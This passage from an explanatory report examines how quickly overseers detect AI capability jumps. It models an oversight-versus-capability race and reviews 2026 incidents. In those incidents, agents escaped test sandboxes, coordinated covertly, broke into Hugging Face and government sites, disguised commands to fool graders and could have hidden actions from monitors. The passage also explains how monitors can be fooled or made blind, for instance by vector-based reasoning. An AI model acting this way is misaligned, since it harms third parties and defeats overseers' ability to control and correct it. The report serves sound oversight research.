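where ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement multiplies software quality. A high total points to acceleration. For doublings, ℓ is 0.27 and the average wait at the start is 4.5 months. If the wait after the fifth doubling lasts one month, it scores +0.72. If it lasts 4.5 months, it scores −1.51. The very first wait scores zero, because both explanations predict the same average for it.

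The next table gives the results if progress really is accelerating. The time left runs until the growth model breaks down.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the verdict | Average time left | 90% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
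| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

With improvements of 1%, the observer reaches a verdict when progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. With doublings, progress is more than 11 times as fast by then. With tenfold gains, it is about 90 times as fast, and the observer has just over a week left on average.

This happens because small improvements provide more data. The number of improvements that the observer needs is roughly

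3.19 ÷ ℓ^(2/3),

as long as ℓ is small. Suppose each improvement has an eighth of the effect. The observer needs four times as many of them, but they arrive about eight times as often, so the verdict takes about half as long. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the observer has only a few waits to compare, and each is partly a matter of luck.

The ideal observer in the table notices each jump instantly and is slow only to recognise that the jumps are coming faster. The two years are the time that recognition takes, not the time people need to notice a tenfold jump. Real overseers may be slow at both. They may miss a jump, learn of it months later or misjudge its size, and any of these would leave them with a worse record of the jumps than the ideal observer's.

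Several other assumptions make the observer's task easier. An observer who doesn't know how often improvements used to arrive may need about 1.59 times as many of them to reach a verdict, although Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. For improvements of 1%, that would raise the number needed from 130 to about 207 and the average wait from 6.6 to about 9.2 months. If the observer doesn't know how large an acceleration to look for, no fixed number of observations is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect. The experiment also assumes that any acceleration begins at the start of the record. It doesn't cover repeating the test every week, which would produce more false alarms.

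Even a test with a 5% error rate leaves doubt. Suppose that before looking at the data, overseers think there is a 10% chance that progress is accelerating. A positive result would raise that chance to 68%. Nearly a third of positive results would be wrong, which might be enough for a company to delay an expensive pause.

Real overseers also have information that the ideal observer lacks. They can find out who is doing the research, inspect a new method, and check whether it removes a known obstacle. A jump that let AI run month-long projects without help would be reason for alarm before anyone had five jumps to compare. Li and colleagues present their figures as illustrations of a model, and the size of an improvement in that model has no direct counterpart in real data.

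### Can oversight keep pace with capability?

AI could help oversee AI as well as make it more capable. Li and colleagues model this as a race in which a fixed share of the AI workforce works on oversight and the rest works on capability. Capability, A, grows as in the earlier model. The ability to oversee AI, S, grows in the same way, with λₛ and βₛ in place of λ and β.

In the long run, the result depends on which of two differences is larger:

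- If λₛ − βₛ is smaller than λ − β, S falls further and further behind A.
- If λₛ − βₛ is larger, S pulls ahead.
- If they are exactly equal, the ratio of S to A settles at a level that depends on the share of the workforce.

With the values used earlier, λ − β is 0.39. Suppose λₛ is 1.0 and βₛ is 0.8, so that the difference for oversight is only 0.2. Oversight then falls behind eventually, whether it gets 10% of the workforce or 50%. (These two values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

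The share of the workforce assigned to oversight still greatly affects how much time there is. With nobody working on oversight, the growth model breaks down after 16.65 months. Moving 10% of the workforce to oversight delays that to about 19 months, and moving 50% delays it to about 44. Two extra years could help overseers even if the model predicts that they would lose in the end.

A company could also raise the share as capability grows. With the same central values, the infinite growth becomes exponential if 47% of the workforce does something other than capability research by the time capability has grown tenfold, and 85% by the time it has grown a thousandfold. But oversight can still fall behind when capability grows more slowly. In another example from the paper, where oversight research gets harder especially quickly, the share going to oversight rises towards 100%. If S and A start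 equal, then by the time A has grown 400-fold, 95% of the workforce is on oversight and S is only about a fifteenth of A.

The ratio of S to A may be the wrong measure of safety. A reliable way to switch off a system might also work on a much more capable one, just as a single cadmium strip could stop Fermi's pile. But if a model learns to avoid being switched off, overseers may need new methods for every increase in capability. Li and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder, how much it gains from extra workers, and how much money it receives.

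### What would shorten the lag, and at what cost?

One proposal is to test after every significant design change, but engineers make many changes and often can't tell which will be significant. If they make 200 edits to a harness in a week, they could test the combined result every Friday and look for the cause only if the score changed unexpectedly. They could find a single responsible edit in about eight tests by undoing half of the remaining suspect edits each time. To respond faster, they could withdraw the whole week's edits before looking for the cause.

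This is much harder for changes to training, because each of the eight tests would need a new run. If each run cost $202,000 and took 198 hours, as R1-Zero's did, all eight would cost about $1.6 million and take 66 days if done one after another. Testing on smaller models would be cheaper, but it could miss a gain that appears only at large scale.

Testing during training would catch some jumps before the model is used. R1-Zero's run lasted just over eight days, so weekly tests would have given one result before it ended and daily tests eight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that this is hard because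 each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, so a new harness added later would fall outside them.

Closer oversight also takes computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If this means a fifth more computing power for the same work, the increase equals about seven weeks of growth at the 4.1-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for training budgets. OpenAI says that its newer safety requirements also slow its releases. A delay of weeks seems small compared with the months of warning that closer oversight could provide, but it slows a company down whether or not a jump ever occurs.

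Competition makes a pause harder to accept. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This argument supports common rules, but a company could also use it to excuse weak rules of its own.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measurements to public authorities and independent auditors. Companies could report the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, to help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. They could also report how they decide to expand a new system's internal use, which important research decisions it influences, and what incidents it has caused. Governments would need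 to pay for people who can check these reports.

Such reports would help an authority see a trend that a company had not recognised or had chosen not to publish. They would be less useful for detecting a sudden jump, because an authority that received them quarterly might wait three months for the first figures after the jump, and those figures would still reflect the staff's own interpretation.

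A more demanding proposal would have independent evaluators test a system before the company uses it internally, or have auditors work inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this with the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. An embedded auditor could ask about a new method on the day it appeared. By contrast, Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days of receiving one. It guarantees a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research and omits information important to judging the risk.

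The duties would be strictest for companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or whose systems pass some threshold of it. This would suit jumps from small design changes better than a limit on training compute would, but regulators would have to rely on the same imperfect tests to decide who had passed the threshold. Governments could also limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, so that an unexpected jump would be a reason to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly written powers of this kind by slowing every company except one it favoured.

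Overseers could also time tests by the pace of progress instead of the calendar. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a 30-day interval between tests covers about a fifth of a doubling. If progress became ten times as fast, the same interval would cover more than two doublings, and overseers would need to test every three days to keep the amount of progress between tests the same. Much of that testing would have to be automated, so people would depend on AI systems to measure what other AI systems can do.

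## How quickly do people notice what AI systems are doing?

In the cases that came to light in 2026, AI developers took between less than a day and at least six months to learn that their systems had gained access they were not supposed to have. These were delays in noticing behaviour rather than capability jumps, and a company that is slow to spot a break-in might still be quick to spot a leap in research skill, or the reverse. But the cases are the best record so far of how long staff with logs take in practice to find out what their systems have done.

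### The incidents of 2026

The systems in the table are agents, models that run in a harness and work through long tasks on their own. Several of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, for which developers switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI gives the dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's incidents, and a later assessment by the company adds a fourth. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) covers the American websites.

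| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model enters outside systems during a misconfigured test (Anthropic) | January | August | September |
| Three more cases in misconfigured tests (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet (OpenAI) | May | One team, around 26 May | August |
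| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September |
| Agents go beyond their instructions on US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | Date not given | Public on 25 September |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |
| A research model gets limited internet access (OpenAI) | 20 September | Same day | By 25 September |

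The Hugging Face attack began with a hacking test that was partly impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents left one another messages on a server that supplied them with software, found a way through that server to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

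OpenAI had already seen parts of this. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the same kind of activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had obtained administrator rights on it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt server starting. The nine days in the table are therefore the most favourable count. The count is 23 days from the alert of 27 June and 69 days from the first message in May.

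Hugging Face noticed sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The attack was already fading, because most of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that the investigators could not establish. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. The cause was in OpenAI's logs, but the two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they found a match.

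OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for incidents. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been there for about three months, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The AI-run search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January case. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR.

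In the Medicare case, the government received notice 84 days after the activity, and the developer had known about the activity for at least ten of those days. The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

### Why people are slow

Nobody could have followed the Hugging Face attack by reading. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It also counted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days. That estimate is optimistic because the messages were long strings of abbreviations and the agents had cut some 5,000 files into nearly a million pieces, according to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that worked with METR on the case. The investigators had to delegate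 much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". On Hugging Face's side, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

Anthropic's records are larger still. After the fourth incident, it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

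But volume can't explain why Anthropic needed only a day once it started. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Outside partners' tests got the least attention. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring elsewhere. Both companies regarded test environments as safe, more or less by definition.

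Staff can also miss a change because they are watching the wrong number. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. The model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, but it had been trained for greater persistence and teamwork. That training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, because doing so finished the task. This is the closest the incidents come to the scenario. A change in training, with no great change in size, altered what a model did, and the company understood this only in hindsight.

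People discounted other warnings, as Knight Capital's staff did with their 97 emails. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the tasks and grading programs its models practise on. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them.

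Psychologists have studied lapses in vigilance since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and to press a key whenever it took a double step. There were 12 double steps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Observers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Reviewing AI logs is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can stop and reread, but real incidents are far rarer than 24 an hour.

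Automated alerts can make people worse at noticing the events the alerts miss. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half also had a computer aid that usually, but not always, announced events requiring a response. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they had been told the gauges were reliable.

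Suppose an AI monitor catches 90% of incidents and a person watches for the rest. If the person catches 59% of what the monitor misses, the students' rate, together they catch 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.59, or about 96%, slightly less than the unaided students caught. The 90% is invented, and trained engineers may do better than students. The comparison also understates the monitor's value when there is too much for anyone to read, because a person without help would catch very little. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a human reviewer will catch most of what its monitor misses.

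### How a design change can remove the record

Much of what investigators know about the 2026 incidents comes from the agents' chain of thought. Models write this text because a transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can do in sequence. For longer reasoning, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back in.

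A fairly small change can remove that need by letting the model feed its internal list of numbers, called a vector, straight back into its first stage instead of converting it into a word. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, and a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model scored 97.0% on one logic test, against 77.5% when it reasoned in words, but only 34.1% on school maths, against 42.9% in words. If the method worked as well at large scale as it did on the logic test, a developer could gain ability and lose the readable record of the model's reasoning in the same step. Sable, the fictional model that reasons mostly in vectors, has this combination.

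Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several competing companies, warned of this loss in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety and listed other ways to lose it. Training that rewards only final results gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning in plain language. Grading the reasoning itself, which OpenAI also advises against, may teach the model to disguise it. They asked developers to measure how well people or programs can monitor each model's reasoning, and to consider the result when choosing an architecture or training method.

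The loss can be accidental. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the error to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues describe recent generations of AI systems in general as harder to oversee. A system's written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring long before the system stops producing it, so neither statement means that Astra reasons in vectors rather than text.

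Even a readable chain of thought can mislead. In July Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had written. It later withdrew that claim. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had the full text from the start but took more than a month to correct its interpretation.

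### Can AI monitors close the gap?

AI systems can do the monitoring if people are too slow. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the monitored model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Detection and response would then take about an hour in total. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

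That is plausible, but by then OpenAI knew what it should have been looking for. Anthropic's results are more informative because they include a failure. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. The hacking filters that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and another product's filters would have blocked two of them. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of them, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Three or four cases are too few to give a failure rate, and Anthropic built some of these monitors in response to those same cases.

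Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but they will still miss 10% if the same false explanations get past both. A monitor that checks actions against a written list of what is allowed may therefore be safer than one that reads the model's stated reasons.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000, Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would produce 4,810 false alarms, while only seven runs in the collection belonged to a known break-in. Whoever reviews those alarms will soon get used to finding nothing.

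Agents may also interfere with the record. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a later review, in which METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs.

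All these monitors look for forbidden acts. At the fictional company with the altered grading rule, the new model spent its first month doing the research staff had asked for, but much better than they realised. A monitor for break-ins would not have raised an alert until the model copied itself to outside machines.

### How long did it take to stop?

Developers usually stopped something on the day they recognised a serious problem. Finding everything that had to stop took longer.

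| What the developer learned | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about agents' activity (OpenAI) | None, the test continued | Agents gained more access |
| 5 July: agents control a server (OpenAI) | Server offline the same day | Hacking tests resumed after two days |
| 19 July: new alert (OpenAI) | Test stopped and first repairs by early 20 July | Two-week pause in some training |
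| 23 July: tests may have reached the internet (Anthropic) | All hacking tests stopped the same day | Riskier training paused for several weeks |
| 20 September: research model reaches the internet (OpenAI) | Pause began the same day | Training resumed after 11 days |

The agents kept extending their access for almost five hours after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running. A company that could not immediately list every running copy of a model would struggle to withdraw one that acted to stay in use.

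The failure of 27 June was different, because the responders had correctly traced the activity and decided to let it continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, work now stops after the most serious alerts unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. That seems right, since finding an explanation can take far longer than it is safe to delay a pause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation of an incident like this one could take weeks or months.

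Stopping quickly works best while a company can still undo what has happened. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments. Because the model had not been released, the delay in noticing set the company back little more than those three days.

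Condon's report linked the September pause to the incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

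OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think that its most advanced models were still on hold. By then, after reviewing past activity, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Most of those cases have no public dates.
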